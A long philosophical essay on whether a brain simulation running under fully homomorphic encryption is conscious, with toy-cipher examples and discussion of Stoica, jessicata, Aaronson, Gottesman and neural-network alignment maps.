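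The encrypted run passes this test. The proof consists of writing down the secret key, checking it against the public key, citing the correctness of the encryption scheme, and decrypting the final state. Its length hardly depends on how many steps the machine ran. The time needed to find the key does not count, just as the difficulty of finding a mathematical proof does not count against the theorem.

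In the same discussion, a critic objected that a proof's length depends on the notation used to write down physics, which people choose. The defender replied that translating between two notations adds only a fixed length to the proof, which is negligible when the simulation is long. This seems right for a brain simulation, although the test gives no sharp answer for short computations. The test also doesn't explain why provability should have anything to do with experience. It is better understood as an account of when a simulation is real. Concluding that the simulation has a mind still requires computational functionalism.

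### What other keys would show

If the right key reveals a person remembering a holiday, perhaps a different key would reveal a person with toothache. In the toy scheme, where the key is 101, one can simply try. The table gives the remainder under each key, followed by the bit it stands for:

| Ciphertext | Key 101 | Key 103 | Key 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 | 7 → 1 | 96 → 0 | 35 → 1 |
| 509 | 4 → 0 | 97 → 1 | 24 → 0 |
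| 714 + 509 = 1,223 | 11 → 1 | 90 → 0 (wrong) | 59 → 1 |
| 714 × 509 = 363,426 | 28 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 64 → 0 |
| 714 × 1,223 = 873,222 | 77 → 1 | 91 → 1 (wrong) | 28 → 0 (wrong) |

Decrypting with key 103 produces a new pair of bits, 0 and 1, whose XOR should be 1. But the sum decrypts to 0 because the remainders, 96 and 97, add up to more than the key. Too much noise spoils a result in the same way. As with key 89 and the AND gate, the history decrypted with key 103 is one in which the machine did not follow the program's rules.

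By chance, 11 of the 31 wrong odd keys with seven binary digits, including 97, are consistent with the first two gates. Multiplying 714 by 1,223 eliminates 97 and six others, and multiplying 509 by 1,223 leaves only 71 and 83. Those two fail when the machine multiplies 714 by 305, another encryption of 0. Each gate eliminates roughly half of the remaining wrong keys, so a wrong key has essentially no chance of producing a coherent history by accident in a brain simulation with trillions of gates.

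The public key usually determines which secret key is correct before the run starts. In the toy scheme, the public key is a list of encryptions of 0, and dividing any number on the list by the correct secret key must leave a small even remainder. If the list includes 305 and 509, 97 cannot be the correct key, because it leaves remainders of 14 and 24, which are even but above the noise limit of 7.

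LWE shows how much public material is enough to determine the secret. The earlier example had four noisy equations with four unknowns modulo 17, and each equation could be off by at most 1. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of errors, and for those particular equations each combination gives exactly one secret, leaving 81 candidates. A further random equation fits a wrong candidate with a probability of 3/17, so after ten more equations the chance that any wrong candidate is left is about two in a million. Real public keys contain far more equations than unknowns, but a machine with only a few ciphertexts and no key material might leave many candidates open.

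Even if two secret keys matched the same public key, both would reveal the same brain, so the encryption would not hide two minds. A scheme is correct only if each secret key decrypts whatever is encrypted with the matching public key, so both keys would have to decrypt an encryption of 1 to 1.

Flipping every bit always gives a workable alternative reading of a simulation, whether it runs plain or encrypted. Stoica gives the example of a device with two switches and a pointer. There are eight ways to label their positions "true" or "false", and the same device can be an AND gate or an OR gate depending on the labels. Flipping all the bits of a brain simulation turns every AND into an OR and relabels every firing neuron as silent. This is harmless for a functionalist, because the flipped description has the same pattern of causes and effects under other names and so does not add a second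 person.

### A cipher in which every key works

With a one-time pad the situation is completely different. Encryption adds a random key bit to each message bit, modulo 2. Suppose the machine holds the ciphertext bits 1 and 0 and XORs them, which gives 1. There are four possible keys for the two bits, and the key for the result is the XOR of the two key bits:

| Key | Hidden bits | Key for the result | Hidden result |
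|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the hidden result is the XOR of the hidden bits. All four keys give a coherent history, and adding more XOR gates would not eliminate any of them. If a brain could run like this, a single run on an encrypted state of N bits would contain 2ᴺ different lives, and nothing about the machine would single out the life the programmers intended.

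A brain cannot run like this, because it needs AND. With message bits a and b and key bits k and l, multiplying the ciphertexts gives

(a + k)(b + l) = ab + al + bk + kl (mod 2)

Recovering ab requires removing al + bk + kl, which depends on the messages as well as the keys, so no key fixed in advance can decrypt the result. And XOR alone is not enough to simulate a neuron. In a circuit made only of XOR gates, flipping a given input either always flips the output or never does. But if a neuron fires when at least two of its three neighbours fired, changing one neighbour's state affects it only when exactly one of the other two fired.

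The pad also fails the test of a fast map. To read the machine's state after 1,000 steps, the key holder has to compute the key for that step by running the same XOR circuit on the original key 1,000 times. This takes as much computing as running the program on the readable data. In FHE, the same features that let the machine multiply hidden bits and keep the decryption short also leave only one coherent reading.

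### One machine, many minds

Stoica argues that an ordinary computer has as many minds as the one-time pad would suggest, if it has any at all. His theorem covers a program that keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier setting. Runs from different inputs then never reach the same state, so they can be pictured as parallel tracks. Swapping any two starting points, along with their whole tracks, gives a reading that obeys the machine's rules at every step, including on the tracks the machine did not take. The result for one input therefore also counts as the result for the other. Even with only three input bits, 720 relabellings of the tracks swap a given pair.

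Stoica illustrates this with a program that checks whether coins worth 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 25 cents are divided fairly between two piles. The program checks only the division that puts every coin in one pile, and finds a difference of 60. A suitable decoding then turns this 60 into the correct answer for any other division. For example, if the second pile gets the 25 and a 5, the decoded difference is 0, so the division is fair. He concludes that the machine had carried out all the checks in parallel, in encrypted form.

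But the decoding in this example moves 5 + 25 = 30 cents to the other pile, which subtracts twice 30 from 60. The machine supplied the 60, but the decoder performs the addition that determines whether the new division is fair. Stoica also imagines somebody decoding an AI's thoughts about one number into its thoughts about another. The key runs the whole program backwards, changes the input and runs it forwards again. He anticipates the complaint that the decoder is doing the computation, and answers that one can apply the combined transformation directly, without splitting it into undoing and redoing. But then somebody has to store that transformation, which he agrees would be very large and very hard to compute. The map for the rock has the same defects.

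From the theorem Stoica derives a dilemma. Either a computer that has a mind has a great many contradictory ones, or minds are not computations. He extends this to brains, which also keep records and do not return to earlier states, and then uses a probabilistic argument to reject the first option for the reader's own mind. Among the minds that a computational brain would contain, those with a reasonably consistent picture of the world are an exponentially small minority. Most would believe things like living on the tenth floor of a single-storey house. Every reading can be swapped with every other, so he gives them all equal probability. Let H be the hypothesis that your mind is a computation and C the fact that you find your mind consistent. If a mind that is not a computation is certain to be consistent, then

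P(H | C) = P(C | H)P(H) / (P(C | H)P(H) + P(not H))

If you start out 99 per cent sure of H, and P(C | H) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, then after learning C you should give H a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁸. Only someone who was already certain of H could remain as confident in it.

Stoica argues that evolution would not have eliminated inconsistent minds, because only the organism has to survive, and the other minds survive with it. One objection is that only a consistent mind could follow his argument. He replies that even among minds that remember reading the paper, most would still be wildly inconsistent about everything else. He accepts that a consistent AI could go through the same reasoning and wrongly conclude that it was not a computation.

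These replies don't address the assumption that all readings are equally probable, which the argument depends on. The readings are interchangeable if they only have to obey the machine's rules, but not if the map behind each one must also be short and fast. Nearly all ways of relabelling a large set of states have no description much shorter than a complete list, so this requirement excludes them. Excluding them removes the symmetry among the readings, and with it the reason for thinking P(C | H) is tiny.

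Stoica would object that computer science has no such restriction, since it accepts any reading and a universal machine can imitate machines with a completely different structure. But universal machines do not need unrestricted maps. When a laptop imitates an old games console, its programmers can say in a few pages where the console's memory is, and reading it takes almost no time. Stoica also cites FHE to show how freely a computation can be reinterpreted, but it is a poor example because its map is far more restricted than the ones his theorem requires. His argument would in any case count equally against unencrypted and encrypted minds.

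### Unrestricted maps in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem when they try to find out whether a network uses a particular algorithm. One method uses an *alignment map* to translate a layer's activity into new variables, and treats some of them as the algorithm's variables. The researchers then replace these variables with their values from a run on another input, translate back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. This is a causal test, much like the one Chalmers proposes for computation in general.

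Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted alignment maps the method always succeeds. Any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, provided that

- the possible inputs form a countable set;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
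- the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm under test first determines the order in which the names occur. With a sufficiently complex map, untrained models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. A model with 410 million parameters also matched it perfectly at practically every stage of training, although it began to learn the task only at about step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss information that a network uses, while unrestricted maps find whatever one looks for.

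Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. They still keep a permissive definition of implementation, because even a contrived map would in principle tell you how to control the network. In their view, the restrictions should apply to explanation instead. A good explanation has to predict what the system will do in new cases, and a map that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to do so. The experiments support this point, since the match largely disappeared when Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training.

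Restricting researchers to linear maps only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers expect to find. More expressive maps make this more likely. In one of the paper's examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

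Decryption passes the test of predicting new cases. The same key decodes the brain state of a person nobody had thought of simulating when the key was made, and the key holder does not fit the key to recordings of the machine. Decryption also gives the kind of control that Geiger and colleagues have in mind, since changing a hidden bit changes the later hidden bits as the simulator's rules require. An outsider who trained a flexible alignment map on the ciphertexts might well find something that looked like a brain, but if the encryption is secure, the map would fail on new data, as key 97 did at the third gate.

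## Whether it matters where the key is, or that it exists

Drucker put the only key in another galaxy, and for many people this detail is what makes the case disturbing. If the owner of an encrypted simulation decrypts its words every evening, it seems much like an ordinary simulation with a privacy setting. If the key is gone for good, the same machine can seem to be doing pointless arithmetic. jessicata argues that the fate of the key makes no difference. Her argument assumes that a computer can be conscious and that secure FHE is possible, and it adds three premises:

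1. A conscious program can still be conscious when it runs under FHE, if the secret key is available nearby.
2. Moving the key a centimetre further away changes nothing, so moving it a light-year away, centimetre by centimetre, changes nothing either.
3. Destroying a key that is already far away changes nothing.

Together they imply that an encrypted run can be conscious when no key exists anywhere in the universe.

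### A key in the drawer

In support of the nearby-key premise, jessicata compares encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer so that other programs can run inside it. Anyone who thinks a program can be conscious presumably thinks it would stay conscious inside a virtual machine, and FHE with the key at hand looks like another such layer. She also appeals to the principle that you can't get something from nothing. Suppose a company uses brain emulations as office workers and encrypts them, hoping to get the work done without anybody experiencing it. It then decrypts their reports, which might include papers about consciousness. She thinks it would be odd if encryption removed the experience but the papers still got written.

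Anyone who rejects this premise needs a theory of mind that allows consciousness in silicon but rules it out in an encrypted simulation, even when the key is at hand. jessicata calls such a theory "picky quasi-functionalism". She adds that anyone who knew it to be true would also know that we are not living in an encrypted simulation, which seems a lot to know about ultimate reality. This last point is weak, because if characters in novels have no experiences, then we know that we are not characters in a novel, and few people find that presumptuous.

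The something-from-nothing principle is more useful, but it mainly supports a conclusion about computing. Decrypting a paper takes far less computation than writing one, so the encrypted machine must have done the writing. (With a giant table of answers, by contrast, whoever filled in the table did the work.) A critic can consistently accept all this and still say that the machine wrote the papers without feeling anything. Concluding that the machine has experiences requires the further claim that work of this kind always brings experience with it, which is computational functionalism again.

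It is also unclear what difference a "nearby" key makes. The machine goes through exactly the same states whether the key is in a drawer or the drawer is empty. A functionalist who thinks the machine is conscious when the key is in the drawer therefore has no reason to attribute its consciousness to the key being there, and need not consider the rest of the argument.

The word may be appealing because people imagine a different case, in which somebody is using the key. A device encrypts what the simulated person sees and decrypts what they say, so visitors can talk with them. Someone could accept that this larger system is conscious but deny that the machine would be conscious without the device. Unplugging the device is a definite physical change, unlike moving a key, and none of the three premises covers it. It corresponds to the last step of the neuron-by-neuron argument, when somebody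 removes the final decryption.

jessicata could fill this gap with her office workers. Let the company leave the device unplugged from Monday to Thursday and plug it in on Friday. The papers are already finished by then, in encrypted form. If experience requires the device, either nobody experienced writing them or the decryption on Friday caused experiences earlier in the week. Causing experiences in the past is hard to believe in. Saying that nobody experienced the writing is consistent, but the workers would remember Tuesday on Friday, in detail, and they would be wrong about having felt anything.

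### A light-year in small steps

Let C(n) mean that the system is conscious when the key is n centimetres away. The premise about distance can then be written as an argument:

C(0)

If C(n), then C(n + 1)

Therefore C(N)

A light-year is about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ centimetres, so N is close to a billion billion.

Arguments of this form have a bad reputation. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet if you remove enough grains, only one is left. The usual lesson is that "heap" has a vague boundary, and that differences too small to notice can add up. Experience could fade in the same way. If every centimetre took away one part in 10¹⁸ of the original experience, nobody could detect the effect of a single step, but about 95 per cent of the experience would be gone after a light-year.

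jessicata anticipates this possibility and finds it no better than a sudden loss. If there is a sharp boundary, moving the key one centimetre ends the experience and moving it back restores it. If the experience fades, it does so without affecting anything the system does. She also points out that the company could finish the run while the key was far away, then fetch the key and decrypt the papers. They would be the same papers.

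The heap comparison misses why the premise is plausible. Whether something is a heap depends on the number of grains, so removing one slightly changes what matters. The distance to an unused key, however, plays no part in how the machine works. The argument could therefore move the key a light-year in a single step with the same justification, and moving it by centimetres makes the argument look more vulnerable than it is.

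Distance could matter indirectly if consciousness depends on whether anybody could retrieve the key. jessicata limits the distance to a light-year so that retrieval remains possible in principle. If the key were in another galaxy, the expansion of the universe could eventually carry it so far away that no signal from it would ever reach the machine. On this view, the experience would have to stop when the key crossed that limit, although nothing would happen to the machine at that moment. Destroying the key raises the same problem.

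### Destroying a distant key

The premise about destruction rests on locality. If the key is a light-year away, destroying it cannot affect the machine for at least a year. If the simulated person's experience stopped at once and this changed what the machine did, people could send messages faster than light by destroying keys and watching machines. So if the experience does depend on the key, it must do so in a way that never affects what the machine does. According to jessicata, this raises the same problems as philosophical zombies, imagined beings that are physically and behaviorally just like us but have no experiences.

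However, locality in physics only limits what can influence what, and some facts about a person can change at a distance without any influence. A woman on Earth becomes a widow when her husband dies on Mars, even though the news takes minutes to reach her and nothing in her body has changed. Someone who rejects the premise can say that being conscious is like being a widow in this respect. The mental would then supervene on the physical state of the whole universe, but not on that of the machine alone.

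This position is coherent but hard to accept for headaches. A woman can be widowed without knowing it, and a person whose headache depended on a distant key could similarly be wrong about whether they had a headache, however closely they attended to how they felt. Relativity adds a further problem, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are happening now. Suppose a key one light-year away is destroyed. Someone passing the machine at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the earth's speed around the sun, would place the destruction nearly an hour earlier or later than someone sitting beside the machine. Whether the person still had a headache at lunchtime would then depend on whose clock one used, unless the theory picked out one observer's timing as correct. It is hard to imagine a rule settling when someone stopped being in pain, in the way that a legal rule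 can settle when a woman became a widow.

FHE offers another reason to think that destroying the key makes little difference. Destroying the distant copy makes the secret key infeasible to recover, but the machine still holds an encrypted copy for bootstrapping, and the public key normally still determines what the secret key was.

It isn't obvious what it means for a key to exist. A key is a number, and people can destroy copies of a number but not the number itself. The toy scheme's key, 101, is so small that copies of it appear on house doors and buses, and nobody would suggest that these keep the simulation conscious. We could exclude them by requiring that somebody know what the number is for, but then the simulated person's consciousness would depend on what somebody knows rather than on whether the key exists.

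### A guessed key and a key that never was

Suppose somebody destroys every copy of the key and somebody else later guesses it. If experience requires a key, the simulated person's experience stops when the last copy is destroyed and starts again when the key is guessed. jessicata objects that the person's behaviour wouldn't change at either point. The person could be mid-sentence both times and would finish it normally.

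She notes that a critic might say the search for the key, and not the encrypted run, produced the experience, since trying every possible 630-bit key could take more than 10¹⁸⁹ attempts, which is real computational work. She finds this very doubtful because searching for a key is nothing like simulating a brain. One can add that the same search would find the same key if the encrypted run had been a weather forecast, and that a lucky first guess would take almost no work but the decrypted thoughts would be identical.

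The hardest case for views that rely on the key is one in which nobody ever had it. jessicata notes that a machine's random starting state could happen to be an encrypted brain, though she accepts that this is very unlikely. Even in the small example of learning with errors, a set of fourteen random equations has a secret that fits it only about twice in a million tries. Real key material is much larger, so a memory filled at random would almost certainly not be an encryption of anything. An argument about a typical random memory would therefore not be about a simulated brain.

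Chance could still produce a machine whose memory matches, bit for bit, that of a machine programmers set up by encrypting a brain. This case isolates the role of history. The same key decrypts both machines, although nobody has ever written it down for the one set up by chance. jessicata extends locality to time and holds that experience can't depend directly on the distant past, only on what it left behind. If so, either both machines are conscious or neither is.

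Somebody could reply that history often does matter. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, and perhaps a ciphertext is about a toothache only if someone produced it by encrypting data about a toothache. But history more plausibly determines what the data represent to other people than whether anything hurts. The reply also conflicts with computational functionalism, since the two machines carry out the same computation on the same data.

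Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from the same possibility. They argue that if the way a ciphertext came about affects the resulting experience, then a ciphertext made by encryption and an identical one from a random number generator could produce different experiences. Nobody could then simulate a conscious experience, they conclude, because it would be completely unclear which of many identical texts would produce the experience somebody wanted. This conclusion doesn't follow, because an engineer who believed that history mattered could use the right history by encrypting the brain state of the person they wanted to simulate. Wegloop and Vach do show that someone who relies on history can no longer say that the program and its input are enough to determine the experience.

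### Decrypting at the end or at every step

In an online discussion in 2017, one participant imagined encrypting the complete state of his brain and sending it to someone who would simulate a year of brain activity under FHE. He would decrypt the result and have the brain state of a person who had lived another year. He asked whether that year would contain any experience, and whether it mattered if he decrypted the state at the end, decrypted it after every step, or deleted the key before the run began.

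Decrypting the result at the end is the easiest of these to assess, because the run is already over and decryption could affect the year's experience only by changing the past. It can greatly affect what happens next, since the owner can start an unencrypted simulation from the decrypted state and talk to the person.

Whether decrypting every step matters depends on what happens to the decrypted states. Suppose the run has 10,000 steps and the owner only makes copies of the decrypted states. The owner might decrypt all 10,000 states, every hundredth one, or just the last. The machine does the same thing in each case, and the final brain contains the same memories. If decryption produced the experience, the person would have lived through 10,000 moments, a hundred moments or one, but would remember the same year each time. The copies are also a poor candidate for the missing experience because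 they are only records, and none of them causes the next.

Suppose instead that the machine decrypts each state and encrypts it again before continuing. Readable brain states are now part of the causal chain, but all the simulated neural activity is still computed under encryption. Someone who thinks encrypted computation can't produce experience therefore has little reason to think a brief readable pause between steps would change that. Someone who thinks experience requires readable states at regular intervals would have to say how often. Programmers choose how long a step lasts, and there is no obvious reason why an experience should depend on whether they chose a millisecond or a tenth of one.

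The 2017 discussion also raised a puzzle for people who think the encrypted year does contain experience. How could the simulated person know their own thoughts without the key? One participant answered that he couldn't decrypt his own brain either, because he wasn't aware of his neurons and couldn't match them to his thoughts if he were. This seems right. When people notice that they are anxious, one part of the brain responds to another, and they don't have to measure any voltages. In the encrypted run, the simulated counterpart of the responding part receives and produces ciphertexts, and the hidden bits are related as they were without encryption, so the person doesn't need the key. But this answer depends on the assumption that the hidden bits are real states of the machine, so it removes an objection to encrypted minds without giving an independent reason to believe in them.

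Another participant said he would not agree to the procedure himself, though he thought that losing the key would change nothing from the simulated person's point of view. He worried that he wouldn't arrive where he meant to go, and said he would refuse teleportation for the same reason if he learned that the operators had lost the key to the receiving booth. Reluctance to enter an encrypted simulation with no key is therefore poor evidence of doubt about its consciousness, because being trapped there is a good reason to refuse whether or not one would be conscious.

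### What the key allows people to prove

A reader of Aaronson's 2014 talk suggested that the key lets people prove that the encrypted brain is conscious, but doesn't make it conscious. In the reader's story, three office employees each wear the key to their own encrypted program. All three programs have the same design and are working on the question "Are you conscious?" One employee decrypts the answer and finds a new and convincing proof that the program is conscious. A second employee's program is running at the same time, but he gets his key wet before he can read its answer. A third reads her program's proof and ruins her key afterwards.

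It would be strange to conclude that water damage to a key had ended an experience. The third program had already proved that it was conscious, and the unread program has the same design as two that succeeded. Even the colleague who never read his program's answer says, roughly, that it has lost the ability to prove that it is conscious, which is different from losing consciousness.

The story makes this easier than it would really be, because it supplies a convincing proof of consciousness, which nobody has. A real key holder would decrypt a sentence such as "I have a headache", which is no better evidence of consciousness than the same words from an unencrypted simulation. The key does let its holder establish, almost beyond doubt, that the machine carried out the brain simulation correctly. Whether this counts as evidence of experience depends on what one already believes about simulated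 brains.

Some evidence also remains after a key is lost. The programmers may have kept notes on whose brain they encrypted, and they could have run a second copy under another key and read its output. If that copy spoke normally for a year, it would be reasonable to think the sealed copy went through a similar year. In Drucker's case, the machine's builders presumably know what they started. Someone who finds the machine without records has much less evidence, but the difference is in what they know.

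### A computation split between two machines

The discussion of jessicata's post produced a variant in which something far away might matter. Two quantum computers carry out a joint computation using *entangled* particles, which are linked so that they can't be fully described separately. Someone who examines either computer alone finds only random noise, but can read the result by bringing the two together. If one computer is sent light-years away, whether the other is still taking part in a mind's computation seems to depend on whether somebody has interfered with the distant one.

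The person who proposed this did not know whether such computers could be built. The known methods he had found were weaker, and needed about as many entangled particles as the computation was large. An ordinary version is easier to analyse. To split a secret bit m between two machines, give one a random bit r and the other m + r, modulo 2. Each machine has a bit that looks random, and the two bits add up to m. To XOR two secret bits, each machine simply adds its own shares. But if the secret bits are a = a₁ + a₂ and b = b₁ + b₂, then AND requires

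ab = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂ (mod 2)

The two middle terms each need one bit from each machine, so in this simple scheme the machines have to exchange messages. They can disguise the messages with extra random bits that somebody dealt out beforehand.

Unlike FHE ciphertexts, one machine's shares fit every possible brain state equally well, as with a one-time pad, so not even unlimited computing power could recover the person's thoughts from that machine alone. If the other machine is destroyed, the information is lost. But the other machine, unlike an FHE key in another galaxy, also does half of the computing and sends messages throughout the run. A functionalist can say that the pair simulates the brain, much as two halves of a brain make up one person, and that destroying either machine stops the simulation.

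The entangled version would be more troubling if it could work without messages. In quantum theory, measuring one of two entangled particles cannot send a signal to the other, so interfering with the distant computer would leave no detectable trace in the near one. But a description of the near computer alone would still omit facts about the pair. If experience depended on those facts, it would not supervene on the near computer's physical state, and jessicata's appeal to locality would fail for that machine. This problem does not arise for the encrypted brain, because the ciphertexts and public material in one place determine every hidden bit.

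### A sealed civilisation

Suppose explorers find a planet-sized computer. They have good reason to think it is running an entire civilisation under FHE and that all the secret keys are lost. They could use the planet for something else. People who have discussed this case online disagree about what the explorers should do, even when they agree that encrypted minds can be conscious.

One argument for replacing the civilisation is that FHE wastes so much computation that the same hardware could support far more people if they ran unencrypted. At a slowdown of 30,000, the computation used for one encrypted person could run 30,000 unencrypted people. The explorers could also make sure that the new people had good lives, whereas the lives on the sealed planet might be worse than anyone can imagine. On this argument, replacement would be better even if the encrypted lives are good.

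The obvious objection is that this means killing everybody on the planet. The person who proposed the original thought experiment replied that people who already exist, and who may want to go on existing, matter more than people who could take their place. He would accept wasting a reasonable amount of computing power for their sake, but did not say how much. This disagreement has little to do with encryption. Somebody who thinks it right to replace existing people with a larger number of happier ones should also consider replacing an inefficient civilisation that isn't encrypted. The only difference encryption makes is that the explorers can't check how the inhabitants are doing.

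Another argument is that explorers should assume the worst because of the secrecy itself. A civilisation could have kept some access open, or provided a cryptographic proof that nothing terrible was happening inside. Suppose there are ten civilisations, graded from 1 for the worst to 10 for the best, and explorers treat any silent one as average. The average is 5.5, so the best civilisation gains by publishing a proof of its grade. The average of the silent ones then falls to 5, which gives the civilisation graded 9 a reason to publish, and the same reasoning applies to each grade below it until only the worst is silent. Explorers who meet a sealed civilisation should therefore expect it to be abominable.

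This reasoning fits civilisations less well than it fits sellers who can cheaply show their goods to buyers who want the same things. The thought experiment's author objected that it assumes civilisations have similar values and so agree on what would count as a good grade. It also assumes that the inhabitants chose to be sealed in, when a few rulers may have chosen for them or it may have happened by accident. The inference is weaker still if a civilisation lost its keys by mistake, because it may be unable to offer any proof now and would have prepared one earlier only if it had expected explorers to come and judge it.

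There are also harmless reasons for secrecy. Another participant thought the most natural explanation was defence, perhaps against the kind of explorers who exterminate civilisations that don't meet their standards. *Cryptographic life* describes a possible AI that sends encrypted parts of itself to run on other civilisations' computers and alone knows its secret key. It solves problems for its hosts in return for computing time, and the encryption is meant to protect it from betrayal. The protection is incomplete as described, because *Cryptographic life* assumes that tampering would spoil the encryption and so be detected. Ordinary FHE lets anyone alter hidden data, as when adding 1 to 714 flips the hidden bit. The AI would need a separate way to check its hosts' work, but it would still have a harmless reason to keep its key secret.

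Those who would leave the planet alone argue that its inhabitants have a right not to be interfered with unless they consent or there is a war. One of them compared the sealed planet to a black hole. Suppose physicists concluded that black holes contain universes, and some people guessed that most universes contain more pain than pleasure. By the explorers' reasoning, it would be right to destroy every black hole. Beings outside our universe could destroy us on the same grounds, since they could not see how our lives were going either.

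The thought experiment's author was prepared to accept the conclusion about black holes. He valued self-determination highly but thought some suffering was bad enough to override it. He also pointed out that a society's right to be left alone can conflict with the rights of its members, who may be its victims and have no way to leave. These are serious objections to an absolute rule, but they don't show how likely such suffering is on this planet. Without some evidence of that, the risk of ending millions of good lives is just as real as the risk of leaving people in torment.

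Another proposal is for the explorers to neither destroy the planet nor ignore it, but to put an AI inside the encryption to inspect the simulated world and stop any atrocities it found. Anyone who can run an FHE program can usually add to it. One participant worried that this would be impossible if the public key were lost too, but in many schemes it would still be possible, because an unencrypted value already works as a ciphertext. In the toy scheme, the number 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so it decrypts to 1 and the machine can combine it directly with encrypted bits. The explorers would still need to work out how the simulation stores its world, which could be infeasible if the builders had hidden the program too. The AI could also never report back, because everything it wrote would leave the machine as ciphertext. The explorers would therefore have to give it power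 over the whole civilisation without ever learning what it had found or done.

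## What an encrypted mind could know that outsiders cannot work out

An AI that entered a sealed civilisation would find out how its inhabitants were living but could never tell the explorers. Daniel Gottesman, a theorist of quantum computing, proposed a smaller case of the same kind, which Aaronson reported in 2022. Alice has some encrypted emails that she wants to read. She has the public key but not the secret key, so decrypting them would take her exponential time. She therefore arranges the following:

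1. A scanner uploads her brain to an ordinary computer, destroying the original.
2. The computer encrypts the program that simulates her, using the public key.
3. It runs the program under FHE, so that the encrypted Alice reads the encrypted emails.

Alice and the emails are now encrypted under the same key, so the machine can compute on both together. If the simulation is conscious, Alice seems to read the emails in plain English, and the run takes only polynomial time.

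In the toy scheme with the key 101, suppose one bit of an email is 1, encrypted as 714. A blank bit of Alice's memory is 0, which she encrypts by adding 509, one of the encryptions of 0 on the public list. Reading the email adds its encrypted bit to the one in her memory, giving 509 + 714 = 1,223, which decrypts to 1. Alice now remembers the email's bit, but an onlooker has only seen one large number added to another.

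Alice could learn more than the emails. The evaluation key contains an encrypted copy of the secret key for bootstrapping, and the machine can show her this copy just as it shows her the emails. She would then know the secret key but still be unable to pass it on. However, encryption doesn't make her better at computing. She would find a thousand-digit number as hard to factor as she did before the upload. She gains access only to data that somebody has already encrypted under that key.

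Anything Alice says leaves the machine as ciphertext. A reader asked whether she could signal another way, such as through the timing of the computation, and Aaronson replied that the encryption scheme would then be insecure. She can return to the outside world if the computer runs everything in reverse, but she then forgets what she read. In the toy scheme, the computer first subtracts the email, 1,223 − 714 = 509, and then removes the encryption, 509 − 509 = 0, which leaves Alice readable but with a blank memory. If the computer only removes the encryption, it gets 1,223 − 509 = 714, which is the encrypted email again.

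Reversing the run erases everything Alice learned inside, including harmless text such as a blog post, which she can read again outside. Another reader wondered how a forbidden answer could be distinguished from harmless text, since both are only strings of symbols, but the reversal erases both and so doesn't require that distinction.

Another objection was that replacing neurons one at a time makes it easier to believe that Alice would survive being uploaded, but an encrypted neuron can't send readable signals to its neighbours. Aaronson suggested keeping the secret key until every neuron was encrypted, then throwing it away before turning to the emails. The reader had pointed out that anyone with the key could read the emails. In many schemes, though, Alice's simulation can become encrypted gradually without the key, because a readable 0 or 1 already works as a ciphertext. If her blank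 memory bit starts as a plain 0, reading the email turns it into 0 + 714 = 714. Her simulated brain would start out readable and become unreadable only as the contents of the emails affected it.

### The thesis that Alice seems to break

The original Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical system can. In *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, the physicist Leonard Susskind (2020) compares it to the principle that rules out perpetual motion machines. If somebody claims to have a device that can compute something a Turing machine can't, he argues, a closer look will show that it breaks a law of physics. An extended version of the thesis adds that a Turing machine can efficiently carry out any computation that a physical system can carry out efficiently. Most experts think the extended version is false, because quantum computers can factor large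 numbers in polynomial time and ordinary computers apparently can't.

Under the *quantum extended Church-Turing thesis*, which replaces the Turing machine with a quantum computer, no physical system can efficiently do a calculation that a quantum computer can't. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. If the emails' encryption resists quantum computers, reading them without the secret key is not in BQP, yet Alice appears to have done it.

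Aaronson presents the story as a reductio ad absurdum, since he expects few people to believe that Alice has refuted the thesis. An outside observer would see an ordinary computer doing an ordinary computation, with no new physical process that solves hard problems. The only unusual feature is Alice, the user, who has changed into something that may or may not still be Alice.

Several readers complained that this brought in consciousness for no reason, since a camera or a Mars rover could register the answer too. Aaronson answered that nobody would be tempted to say a simulated rover had broken the thesis. He also argued that a problem isn't solved just because some agent, somewhere in the description of a system, sees the solution. A quantum computer could prepare a superposition of every possible answer to a puzzle, with a simulated agent checking each one. Some agent would see the right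 answer, but a user who measured the result would almost certainly get a wrong one.

So the person who asked the question has to see the answer, and it then matters whether the encrypted Alice is that person. This is a question about identity as well as consciousness. Somebody could believe that the simulation reads the emails with full awareness and also that Alice died in the scanner. (Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who joined the discussion, denies that the encrypted Alice would experience anything.)

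### The black hole it was meant to match

Gottesman devised the story as a parallel to a puzzle about black holes. The AdS/CFT conjecture says that, for a kind of universe shaped differently from ours, a theory with gravity and a theory without gravity on the universe's boundary describe the same facts. A *dictionary* translates between the two descriptions, but for the inside of a black hole the translation seems to take exponential time. Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani argued in *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality* (2019) that either no quantum computer can apply the dictionary efficiently, or the quantum extended Church-Turing thesis fails for quantum gravity.

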